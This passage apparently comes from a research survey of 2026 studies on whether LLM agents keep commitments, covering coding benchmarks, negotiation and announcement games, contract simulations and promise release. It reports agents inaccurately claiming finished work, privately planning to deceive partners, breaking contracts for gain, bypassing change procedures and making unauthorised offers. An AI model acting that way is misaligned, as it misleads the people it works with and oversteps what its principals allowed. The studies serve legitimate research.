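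Messages made no significant difference to success, but they reduced conflicts between the agents' edits. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they could not. When the researchers used software to resolve simple conflicts, the silent pairs improved more and the advantage of talking disappeared. Conflicts were also less common when an agent set out a plan in its first turn (29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% of the others). The researchers didn't assign agents to plan early, so planning may not have caused this difference, though the difference appeared at almost every level of difficulty.

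The agents mostly agreed on where each would edit and neglected what the code should do. In one task, both had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. One was adding an option to treat capital and small letters as different, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages and more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers and files. The first agent correctly wrote that the letter option should be off by default, but the second reported it as on, and neither noticed the discrepancy. The instructions may have encouraged this focus on location, because they told agents to divide each file into separate line ranges but gave no advice about agreeing on how the features should behave. In Bratman's terms, the agents' plans meshed on where to edit but not on what the program would do.

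### Why fifty runs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- Expectation (42%): one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it were not.
- Commitment (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised, or the agents failed to set up promises that a partner could check.
- Communication (26%): the agents did not exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

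In one run, an agent wrote, "I'll add BOTH parameters (fallback_processor and max_batch_size) to the constructor signature," meaning that it would make one part of the program accept two new settings. It later reported that it had added both. After the merge, the second setting was missing, and the tests that used it failed.

The agent broke its promise, but there is no sign that it gained anything by doing so. It may have mistaken its plan for finished work, or made the change and later undone it, or the change may have been lost in the merge. As with the bypass check, the partner had no way to find out in time. The agent did not defect under the definition used so far for people and animals.

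The percentages add up to 100 without counting ordinary coding errors, even though a single GPT-5 agent working alone failed more than half the tasks. So they describe how coordination broke down in these 50 runs, but they don't measure what share of all failures better teamwork would prevent. The 32% represents only 16 runs.

### What changed with GPT-5.5

In May 2026, the CooperBench project reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 and let the paired agents share code through Git, a standard tool for combining programmers' changes. It also tried a more structured team, made up of a lead and a member with a shared task list and a scratchpad. Each agent wrote one feature, and the lead then combined the features and tested the result.

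| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member with all the team tools | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without a prescribed protocol | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

The claim that pairs succeed only about half as often as a single agent does not hold for this set-up. If we treat the runs as independent, the loose pairs' deficit could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but the full team's lead over a single agent probably is not (p ≈ 0.035). The January pairs had only messages, while the pairs in the rerun could see each other's code, and the project also used a different program to run the agents. The rerun therefore does not show that GPT-5.5 is much better at relying on what a partner tells it.

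Seeing the partner's code caused a new problem in 32% of tasks. The two loosely paired agents copied each other's changes and ended up with identical code, in which both had one feature and neither had the other. The team avoided this by making the lead responsible for the combined result. Its members' edits still conflicted in 79% of tasks, but the lead usually resolved the conflicts. When the team failed, it was mostly because the edits were combined badly and the code would not run, so the arrangement depends heavily on the lead.

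CooperBench then removed the team's tools one at a time on about 50 tasks. The full team passed 31 of 50. Without the task list it passed 20 of 48, and without the scratchpad 15 of 46. Under the protocol, the lead spent time chasing the member to mark jobs as done, and without it the team passed 35 of 50. Every version of the team had a lead, so these tests do not show how much of the improvement came from having one.

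The team's advantage may not carry over to other set-ups. When CooperBench (2026) used a different agent program, the team beat a single agent by only 2 percentage points, a difference within the noise, and loose pairs passed 42% of tasks. The main result of a June report, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), is a method in which the agents work one after another instead of at the same time.

### When two developers ask for different things

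In CooperBench, both agents know from their instructions that they have a partner. But A and B's companies might send them to work on the same program without either agent knowing about the other. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, using 155 pairs of requests. Some pairs are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together, as A's opening code must fit B's saving code. The researchers call the other pairs contradictory because the obvious ways of meeting the two requests clash, although a careful programmer could satisfy both.

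The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested on 85 of the pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent finishes, then the other continues from its code | 54% | 77% |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
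| Both at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Both at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| Both at once, with messages and a copy of the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of three open-weight models and two agent programs gave similar results, so the difficulty persisted beyond the January models. Stronger models have appeared since, and the exact rates may already be out of date.

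A message channel alone helped little, partly because the agents usually wrote early but checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. About a third of messages went unread, and only 21–23% reached the recipient before its first edit. If agent A clearly tells agent B how it will store dates, but B reads the message after writing its own code, the two have not made a plan together.

Agents that knew each other's requests did much better on contradictory tasks. In 85% of those conversations, they named one agent as the owner of the disputed code. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% of runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which can be a sensible plan but means giving up on working together.

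Even without seeing each other's requests, agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory requests and 74% of those about complementary ones. Mediratta and colleagues observe that their agents often tried to honour their commitments and still failed. For example, each agent left merging to the other, or one changed the style of its quotation marks, which created a conflict with code they had already agreed on.

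Taking turns worked better, but the second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. This happened in 15% of handoffs, and in 30% when the second agent could see the history of earlier edits. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request and replaced them. The second agent had no copy of the first one's request, so it may not have realised that the code served another purpose, rather than ignoring the first agent's claim to the work.

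### Agreements that agents abandon when they act

Coding tasks give an agent little reason to break an agreement. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a negotiation game in which breaking one can seem to be to an agent's advantage. Two agents buy from a shared stock of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. Each sends up to five messages, and then both buy at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the stock, both get nothing for that round.

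The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Every model could find the best joint purchase by itself when it had all the information, but pairs had to find it by talking. When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs earned 18.0% of the highest possible joint score without messages and 63.2% with them. Messages raised the share from 29.0% to 75.3% when interests conflicted mildly, and from 56.8% to 87.2% even when both agents could have everything they wanted.

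Talk probably helps more in this game than in CooperBench because the agents only need to agree on quantities. Coding partners who agree on line numbers still have to agree on how their features will behave. The game also has no software to resolve conflicting choices when agents don't talk.

Agents did not always keep their agreements. Yao and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts, and it found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of rounds, and in 41.7% of rounds where the pair ordered too much. These labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, and they cover some very loose agreements. In one example, an agent said only that it was "leaning toward fiber combinations" and then bought mostly silicon. It had hardly made a promise, but it may well have misled its partner on purpose, since it had complained in its private notes that the partner lied to it in the previous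 round.

Two other transcripts contain clearer agreements. In the first, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 of the 10 units of wood, and its partner accepted. When the agent came to buy, it recalled in its notes roughly how much stone the partner would take, but not its own limit on wood. It ordered all 10 units, the partner ordered 2, and both got nothing. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". But the agent also calculated in its notes that the extra wood would double its reward from 9 points to 18, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation.

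In the second transcript, an agent built on Qwen 3.5 Flash offered to take 6 stone and leave 4. The partner accepted and placed its order. The first agent then calculated that it could earn 27 points with more stone, announced that it would take all 10 units, and ordered them. This looks like a failure of commitment, since the agent replaced a plan it had proposed with one it liked better. It was also a mistake, because the agent assumed that its partner could still get some stone, but the combined order left both with nothing. The announcement came too late to warn the partner, which had already placed its order.

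*When Plans Collide*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a game that matches the one in *Talk is Cheap*, so the two papers probably report the same project. *When Plans Collide* takes three stages from Bratman's account of shared intention and identifies failures at each. Agents may not learn enough about each other's needs, they may not form a joint plan, or they may agree on one and then act against it. Agents can break a commitment only at the last stage, because they have no agreement before then.

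The game may not require agents to share an intention in Bratman's sense. Bratman requires each party to intend that they act together, but each agent here earns points for its own projects. Two agents that split the wood may have agreed only to keep out of each other's way, like neighbours who divide up parking spaces. A failure to keep such an agreement still matters, but it does not show that the agents ever shared an intention.

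### Which data can tell skill from commitment

In some tasks, agents have so little to gain from selfishness that we can attribute failure to a lack of skill. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same maze map with different squares hidden and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation, two Grok 3 agents used the same pair of numbers for different squares, because one gave the row first and the other gave the column first. The first agent deferred to its partner's map and apologised for its suggestion. Both agents were trying to help, and neither could have gained from the confusion.

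Testing each agent's work separately can isolate a different kind of failure. When a single agent worked on Mediratta and colleagues' tasks, 92% of its failures involved code that did not do what the tests required. When two agents worked at the same time on contradictory requests, 58% of the failures came from halves of the code that worked separately but not together. In those runs, the agents could write the code but failed to coordinate. The tests cannot show whether an agent misunderstood the agreement or disregarded it, but a record of which messages it had read can rule out some explanations, since an agent that never opened its partner's message did not knowingly ignore what it said.

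Researchers can also question agents as they work. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran four classic teamwork exercises with LLM agents and, after every action, asked each agent about the state of the task, its partners' intentions and its own reasoning. They also told some agents to keep track of their teammates. In the standard version of a trading exercise, Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents accepted 67% of proposed trades with these instructions and 37% without them, but only a third completed all their orders in either case. Researchers could ask an agent just before it acts what it has agreed to, which would help show whether it has forgotten. The answers are only self-reports, though, and the question may remind the agent of its promise.

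A variation on the negotiation game provides the best evidence that abandoned agreements are not just misunderstandings. Yao and colleagues paired Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini and showed each agent the other's projects from the start. Misunderstandings about the game or the partner's plans fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. So the agents were not breaking agreements mainly because they misjudged what their partners needed. They could still have been forgetting what they had agreed to do, and Yao and colleagues say that such breakdowns still need to be separated from rational defection.

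An experimenter could separate them by independently varying whether the agent sees the exact agreement again just before buying and how large a reward it gets for breaking the agreement, which it would keep even if its partner lost out. If the agent had merely forgotten, the reminder should help and the size of the reward should matter little. If it still broke the agreement after the reminder, and did so more often as the reward grew, poor memory would not explain its behaviour.

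## Whether LLM agents keep promises that cost them something

An agent that keeps a promise when doing so is in its interest might have acted the same way without promising. If a contract fines whoever drops out, A can't learn from B saving code whether B takes its word seriously. A can learn more under the original payoffs, where B's company gets 5 if B stops and 3 if B carries on while A is writing its half. Suppose B promised to carry on, remembers the promise and is able to keep it. If B writes the code when a similar agent that had promised nothing would have stopped, B wrote it because of the promise.

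A broken promise shows that the promise was not enough to make the agent keep it, but the agent may still have been obliged to. In experiments from 2026, models told to maximise their payoff often broke promises when doing so increased that payoff. A sentence or two instructing them not to break promises prevented most of these breaches.

### Announcements in six games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-round games for three to five players. Each prompt gave the rules, an action that the model had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements. The model then had to say what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

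In one game, three players each have five tokens and may put any number into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. Suppose all three announce that they will contribute everything. If they all do, each gets 1.5 × 15 / 3 = 7.5 tokens. If one contributes nothing, that player keeps 5 tokens and gets 1.5 × 10 / 3 = 5 from the pool, for a total of 10, while the other two get 5 each. A player who breaks their word therefore gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5.

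Other deviations hurt nobody. In a fishing game, three players may each catch up to five fish, but if the total is more than nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In one scenario, the model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches only one fish, the lake survives and all three keep their catch. The study counts this as a lie, even though it leaves every player better off.

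Shi and colleagues therefore sort deviations by who benefits, assuming the other players do what they announced. The last column of the table shows how often the models made each kind of deviation when the scenario allowed it.

| Kind of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
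| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

The selfish row is the closest to a test of promises that an agent would gain by breaking, and its rate is well below the headline figure. But the models did not necessarily hold back because of what they had announced. The researchers tested each possible announcement equally often, so an agent that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in a game with two options and five-sixths of the time in a game with six. With three games of each type, its average would be 66.7%. GPT-5-mini averaged exactly that, departing 50% of the time in every two-option game and 83% in every six-option game, so its announcements probably did not influence its choices.

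Qwen3-30B did the opposite in the token game and always contributed what it had announced, even when this lowered its own payoff. It also tended to keep its word when doing so helped nobody. In another game, where the reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, it stuck to its announcement in about four-fifths of scenarios, although changing its effort would have raised its own payoff without harming anyone. It may have been repeating the number in its prompt rather than honouring a promise.

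The models seldom wrote that they were breaking their word. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations, and about half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. Only 16% described the deviation as something like a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned strategically about it, such as by noting that others might deviate too. That share was 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3% for GPT-5-mini.

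The researchers conclude that most of this promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than deliberate deception. That is plausible, but the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning their models display. The records also contain mismatches between reasoning and action. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning favors keeping its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded action is a catch of five. The study took each recorded action from a vote over five runs, which may explain the discrepancy.

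On Gilbert's account, none of this tests joint commitment, because the experimenters wrote the announcements and nobody accepted them. Each model played alone against a description of what others had announced. Each game lasted one round, so nobody could complain afterwards or refuse to deal with the model again. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned announcements would probably break their own. This doesn't follow, because a speaker may feel less bound by words someone else supplied.

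### Announcements the agents chose themselves

A follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*, removed two of these limits. Groups of five agents played versions of the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, chose what to announce publicly and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

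How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the lowest-effort game but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for the rest. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the lowest-effort game and 96.7% in a game where diners split a restaurant bill. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

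Claude's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the lowest-effort game players earn the most by keeping their word as long as the others keep theirs. With the payoffs from the first study, each player gets three times the lowest effort minus twice their own. If everyone announces 5 and makes that effort, each gets 15 − 10 = 5. A player who drops to 4 gets 12 − 8 = 4.

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agents' private plans. These agents planned from the start to say one thing and do another, rather than promising sincerely and then giving in to temptation. They probably made no joint commitment on Gilbert's account, which requires real readiness as well as the expression of it. However, the plans are text that the models produced, and may not reflect what determined their actions.

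Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the whole group. In the restaurant game, five Llama agents kept announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than if they had done as they said. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but ordered the expensive dish, so each got 2 points instead of the 3 they would have had if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

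Experience made some agents more reliable. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the token game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first, but fewer than one in ten by the last rounds. This fits the incentives view, because the agents kept meeting the same partners. But GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the volunteering game, where the share of announcements it broke rose from 10% to more than 30%, perhaps because it learned that others would volunteer.

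In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If A and B run on different models, they may therefore differ in how binding they consider "Agreed".

### A catering contract

In these games the agents announced what they would do, but nobody had to accept it. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested something closer to an agreement. In their simulation, ContractSim, a written contract between a customer and a caterer sets the price of each dish, what the caterer will deliver in each of five weeks and what the customer will pay in each of six. Payment and delivery weeks alternate, starting and ending with a payment. In most versions ingredient prices vary, supplies fall short and stock spoils, so even a willing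 caterer may fail to deliver.

Nothing forces either side to keep the contract, whereas contracts in CT-Bench are enforced. The two sides also cannot communicate once the contract takes effect, so neither can ask to be released from it or warn the other of a problem.

The researchers define three kinds of party as standards for comparison:

- A rational complier does as well for itself as it can while keeping to the contract. Formally, it maximises its expected payoff among plans that satisfy the contract with a probability of at least 95%, assuming that its partner also complies.
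- A rational exploiter does whatever pays best against a complier, without regard to the contract. In this game, that means never paying or never delivering.
- A rational conditional complier acts as a complier until it sees its partner break the contract. It then does what is best against an exploiter, which is to stop dealing.

Three language models each played both roles in 180 ready-made contracts. Their prompts included the false statement that they had negotiated the contracts. The table shows the results when the partner was a conditional complier, a program that cooperated for as long as the model did. The last row for each role shows the results when the program took the model's place.

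| Role | Player | Broke the contract first | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 |
| Customer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 |
| Customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366 |
| Customer | Conditional complier | 0% | 344 |
| Caterer | Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 54 |
| Caterer | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 41 |
| Caterer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 55 |
| Caterer | Conditional complier | 3% | 49 |

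GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 83% of its turns as a customer, but it typically withheld the final payment, which was due after all the food had arrived. The earlier payments served the customer's own interest, because it still needed the next delivery and a caterer that goes unpaid will stop cooking. The customer gained nothing from making the final payment.

Claude Opus 5.5 classified the first breach in each game from the breaching model's reasoning and its record of payments and deliveries. It judged an average of 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches to be deliberate. The caterers' results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 meant to break the contract in 89% of its classified breaches, while about two-thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. One Claude caterer delivered as promised until the ingredients cost more than the remaining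 payments, then stopped to save money.

In the uncertain environments, the models broke contracts that a careful party could keep 95% of the time about as often as contracts it could keep only 55% of the time, so difficulty was not the main reason for the breaches. The models were also quick to stop cooperating with a partner who cheated. They retaliated against an exploiter in at least 89% of the games where they had the chance, although Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 as a caterer before it stopped cooperating.

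Sajja and colleagues then tried two additions to the models' instructions. One told the models to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side had, and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. The other said that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they broke this one. These additions cut the rate of breach from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. With both, the customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, so most of their advantage had come from cheating. The caterers' payoffs ended up well below the conditional complier's, perhaps because a caterer that refuses to default has to buy spare ingredients.

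The warning about future contracts worked even though the experiment gave the models no later contract to lose. They responded to the description of an incentive, so it is hard to separate the effect of incentives from that of instructions.

ContractSim is closer than the announcement games to what Gilbert means by an agreement, because both sides are supposed to have accepted the same plan. But it has no condition without a contract, and a customer who had only a loose arrangement with the same caterer would also have reason to pay until the last week. Comparing how often customers make the final payment with and without a contract would show whether the contract itself has any effect.

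### Promises with nothing behind them

A promise can also fail when the agent has nothing to gain from breaking it. *Empty Commitments* examines promises to act after the current turn when the agent's tools and software give it no way to do so. For example, a chatbot may say "I will remind you tomorrow" even though it runs only when someone writes to it. In the running example, B might promise to message A when the saving code is finished, although B's company has set B up to run only when a person starts it.

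The researchers gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. In 37.2% they promised something they could not do, and in 8.7% they said they had already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate of 4.4%, mostly because it told users plainly that it could not help or how they could get the reminder another way. These figures come from an automated checker that used GPT-6.1 Sol as its judge, so the model also graded its own replies. Comparison with human judgements suggests that the checker flagged too many replies, but even by the most cautious estimate, the small models failed in at least 31.5%.

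A short paragraph telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. This suggests that many of the empty promises came from models that wrongly assumed they could. Giving them a tool for scheduling reminders reduced failures to 14.8%, and adding the paragraph then made no further difference. Some still promised a reminder but never called the tool.

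A stricter instruction, to call the right tool or else say no, removed most failures where no tool was available. But where the models could schedule reminders, their rate of refusing feasible requests rose by 8.8 percentage points. An agent can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them, so a low rate of broken promises does not by itself make it a useful partner.

Anyone who knows how an agent is set up can recognize a promise it has no means to keep as soon as the agent makes it. B's promise to make the final payment to a caterer is different, because B is able to pay and nobody can tell from its tools whether it will.

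### Inclination or instruction

The experiments that tested whether models keep promises against their own interest also told the models to pursue that interest. The rules of each game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* end with the line "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." ContractSim gave the customer the "priority" of maximising its private utility. Neither set of instructions said that keeping promises mattered. In one fishing scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take no fish, then took five. It explained that its goal was to maximise its payout and that the rules did not enforce announcements. On that reading, the model was following its principal's instructions when it broke its word to the other players.

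The effect of the added sentences in ContractSim supports this interpretation. If the models had been strongly inclined to cheat, they would have kept cheating after the sentences were added. But they needed the sentences to keep their agreements, so they had no strong inclination to do that either. Most people told to get the best value from a caterer would still assume they had to pay the last bill.

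Instructions also cannot explain why models behave differently under the same prompt. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke more than three times as many contracts as Claude Opus 5, but as the caterer, Claude broke the most of the three models, so neither was more trustworthy in both roles. Claude's behaviour also changed with the story. Sajja and colleagues retold one version of the game as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, with the same probabilities and all sums of money scaled up. Across both roles and several kinds of partner, Claude broke the contract first in 32% of the catering games, 44% of the cleaning games and 57% of the hosting games. A general disposition to keep promises should not vary this much with the service being sold.

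Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, varied whether the prompt explicitly permitted lying. Their agents competed for resources, declared whom they would attack next and could then attack someone else. Agents deceived each other even without permission. Permission made deception more common, mainly in the form of bluffs and diversions rather than attacks on a neighbour they had promised to spare. The agents may have inferred from the competitive game that lying was acceptable, and not permitting lying is different from forbidding it.

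There is also evidence that non-binding messages can influence how models act. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open-weight models played four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds. When each agent could send one non-binding sentence before acting, agents chose the cooperative action 18 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the game. They also changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages.

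Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers an agent's payoff in each round, so messages led these models to cooperate more than their immediate payoffs would. But the study measured how consistently agents acted, not whether they did what they had said. Two of the four models mostly alternated between actions when they couldn't send messages, even in a game where one action was always better. The messages may therefore have made erratic play steadier without the agents treating what they said as a commitment.

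None of these studies tested promises that agents lose something by keeping under the kind of instruction an ordinary company might give, such as to finish the file format and deal fairly with the other firm. They also didn't test the newest models on such promises. GPT-6.1 Sol was tested only on empty promises, and the most recent models tested with a contract that was against their interest to keep were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

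B's company writes B's instructions, and A's company may never see them. If instructions matter as much as ContractSim suggests, a line telling B to maximise its own company's return could be enough to make B stop cooperating once A has delivered, even if A's company has tested the same model and found it reliable.

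## How LLM agents handle release, unstated obligations and repair

An agent could keep all its promises without treating any of them as owed to anyone, just by finishing the tasks on its list. If B owes the saving code to A in particular, A can release B from the promise, but a bystander can't. B may also owe A things they never stated, and must make amends after a lapse. Researchers have tested release fairly directly. The evidence on unstated obligations and repair is more scattered, and much of it comes from games where the agents had made no agreement.

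### Who can release an agent from its promise

Wei and colleagues put an LLM agent into a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the agent to book a room once an agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Later, somebody may post a message that seems to cancel the request. After more office chatter, a bot announces that the agenda is final, and the agent either books the room or does not. The researchers combined eight kinds of promise with three wordings, two delays, two versions of the company's instructions and fifteen situations, such as a cancellation by Alice, by her manager or by nobody. Of the resulting 1,440 episodes, they used 360 to tune the prompts and took their results from the other 1,080.

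Under their rule for standing, which follows Singh's, only Alice or someone she or company policy has authorised can cancel the promise, so rank alone is not enough. If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the agent should ask her. Anyone can supply a fact, so if a colleague says the room is closed on Friday, the agent should check. If Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the agent to go ahead after all, the promise stays cancelled.

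An agent can mistakenly carry out a promise after someone entitled to cancel it has done so, or drop a promise because someone without that right told it to. A fair test has to count both errors, because an agent could avoid the first by dropping every promise, or the second by never dropping any.

Smaller models mostly erred by carrying out a promise after being released from it. Qwen3.5-9B did the task in 69% of runs after the creditor, the person it had promised, cancelled directly. In one run it replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booked the room a few turns later. Larger models mostly erred by dropping a promise on a peer's direct word. When the company had no stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B did this in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%.

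The figure for gpt-6.1-sol slightly overstates the problem, because the model also failed to act in 17% of runs where nobody had cancelled. In all of those failures, it had promised to post an announcement, but the request didn't include the text. The model sensibly asked for the text and never got it. Excluding promises of that kind, it still dropped its commitment on a peer's word at least 80% of the time.

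Rank mattered most when the message was vague. gpt-6.1-sol dropped a task in 22% of runs when a peer hinted that it was unnecessary, and in 86% when the manager did. It checked with the creditor in 89% of runs when a peer reported a cancellation second-hand, but never when the manager did. It was the only model that usually ignored a colleague who tried to revive a cancelled promise; the other five acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs.

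### A stated policy and a ledger

A one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel a request corrected much of the second error. The share of runs with a correct response rose from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B. The policy did little for models that lost track of cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62% of its promises after someone with standing had released it from them, and gpt-6-luna's rate of doing so rose from 21% to 49%.

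Wei and colleagues also showed the models a note of whom each promise was owed to. The note made three of the models more likely to carry out cancelled promises, because it still listed a promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. The agents needed a record of what had happened to each promise since it was made.

The researchers therefore gave five models a ledger to keep. For each promise, the agent recorded what it had promised, to whom, and whether the promise was open, released, done or on hold. The ledger's instructions left out who may release a promise, so that the researchers could test the ledger with and without the policy.

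| Model | Carried out a released promise, without and with the ledger | Correct with neither | Correct with policy | Correct with ledger | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67%, 6% | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4%, 0% | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53%, 4% | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32%, 24% | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21%, 0% | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

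The first column of results is for runs without the policy. The ledger almost eliminated the first error in every model except Llama. But on its own it improved overall accuracy little, because in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs the agents also recorded cancellations by people with no standing to cancel, and then acted on them. The ledger and the policy together did best in all five models, although the gain over the policy alone clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty only for gpt-6-luna.

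Letting a model reason before it acted had a similar effect to the ledger. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 33% of the promises it had been released from, down from 67%, and Gemma carried out 9%, down from 53%. Without the policy, however, reasoning also made both models more likely to drop a promise when the wrong person tried to release them from it.

The errors therefore seem to come from lost information and a habit of obeying whoever spoke last, and developers can correct much of both. That also limits what we can infer about commitment from the good results. An agent that checks with Alice because company policy requires it may be respecting the policy rather than Alice's claim. The researchers had also written the promise for the agent, and the agent gave up nothing by keeping it.

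Alice was a scripted human colleague who had promised nothing in return, so she could release the agent on her own. Ending a joint commitment between A and B would normally require both to agree. Nobody seems to have tested whether an LLM agent asks its partner before stopping, and what it does if the partner refuses, although this is the marker closest to Gilbert's account.

### Helping a partner without having agreed to

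An implicit commitment is harder to test, because an agent may help for other reasons. A good test would check whether an agent is more likely to help a partner that has come to rely on it than one that needs the same help but has had no dealings with it. No study of LLM agents appears to have made this comparison. Several have looked at whether agents help each other without an agreement, which is a first step.

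Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, had five copies of a model estimate hidden mathematical functions from a limited number of test points. Each agent's score depended only on its own estimates. The instructions mentioned a message board but no other agents. When all five agents had the same functions, GPT-6 Astra agents posted a total of about 35 messages per run, and Google's Argon 4 agents posted about 29. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Access to the board raised Argon 4's average score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect.

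Posting took the agents little effort, and they could benefit if others posted too. The models that learned from each other posted more when they had more functions in common, and least when they had the most test points of their own. Hoping to get something back explains this pattern about as well as wanting to help does. Neither motive requires a sense of obligation, and the Claude agents that stayed silent had not broken an understanding with anyone.

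Agents can help partners they don't know about. In the experiment from *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, one group of agents left its half of the work in the memory store in 48 of 50 runs. Nobody had told these agents they had a partner, so they can't have thought they owed the work to one. Likewise, A's code may benefit from B's tidy habits.

Agents also do each other favours. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), one coding agent generally could not finish its task unless another agent changed code that the second agent owned. Each agent saw only its own test results and earned points only for those. The owner still made the change about 70% of the time and refused outright about 4% of the time. About 84% of the favours followed a request, and the rest were volunteered. Such favours can also do harm, because they can bypass the required procedure for changes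 and hurt teams that are not present.

Some agents go further and offer to owe another agent a favour. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents acted for two employees, 31 of 180 agents made such an offer to the other employee's agent, for example a review or "I owe you one". Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 runs and gpt-5.6-sol in none. None of the employees who would have had to return the favours had authorised the offers. The offers hardly mattered to the agents that received them, only one of which cited an offer among its reasons for taking on the task.

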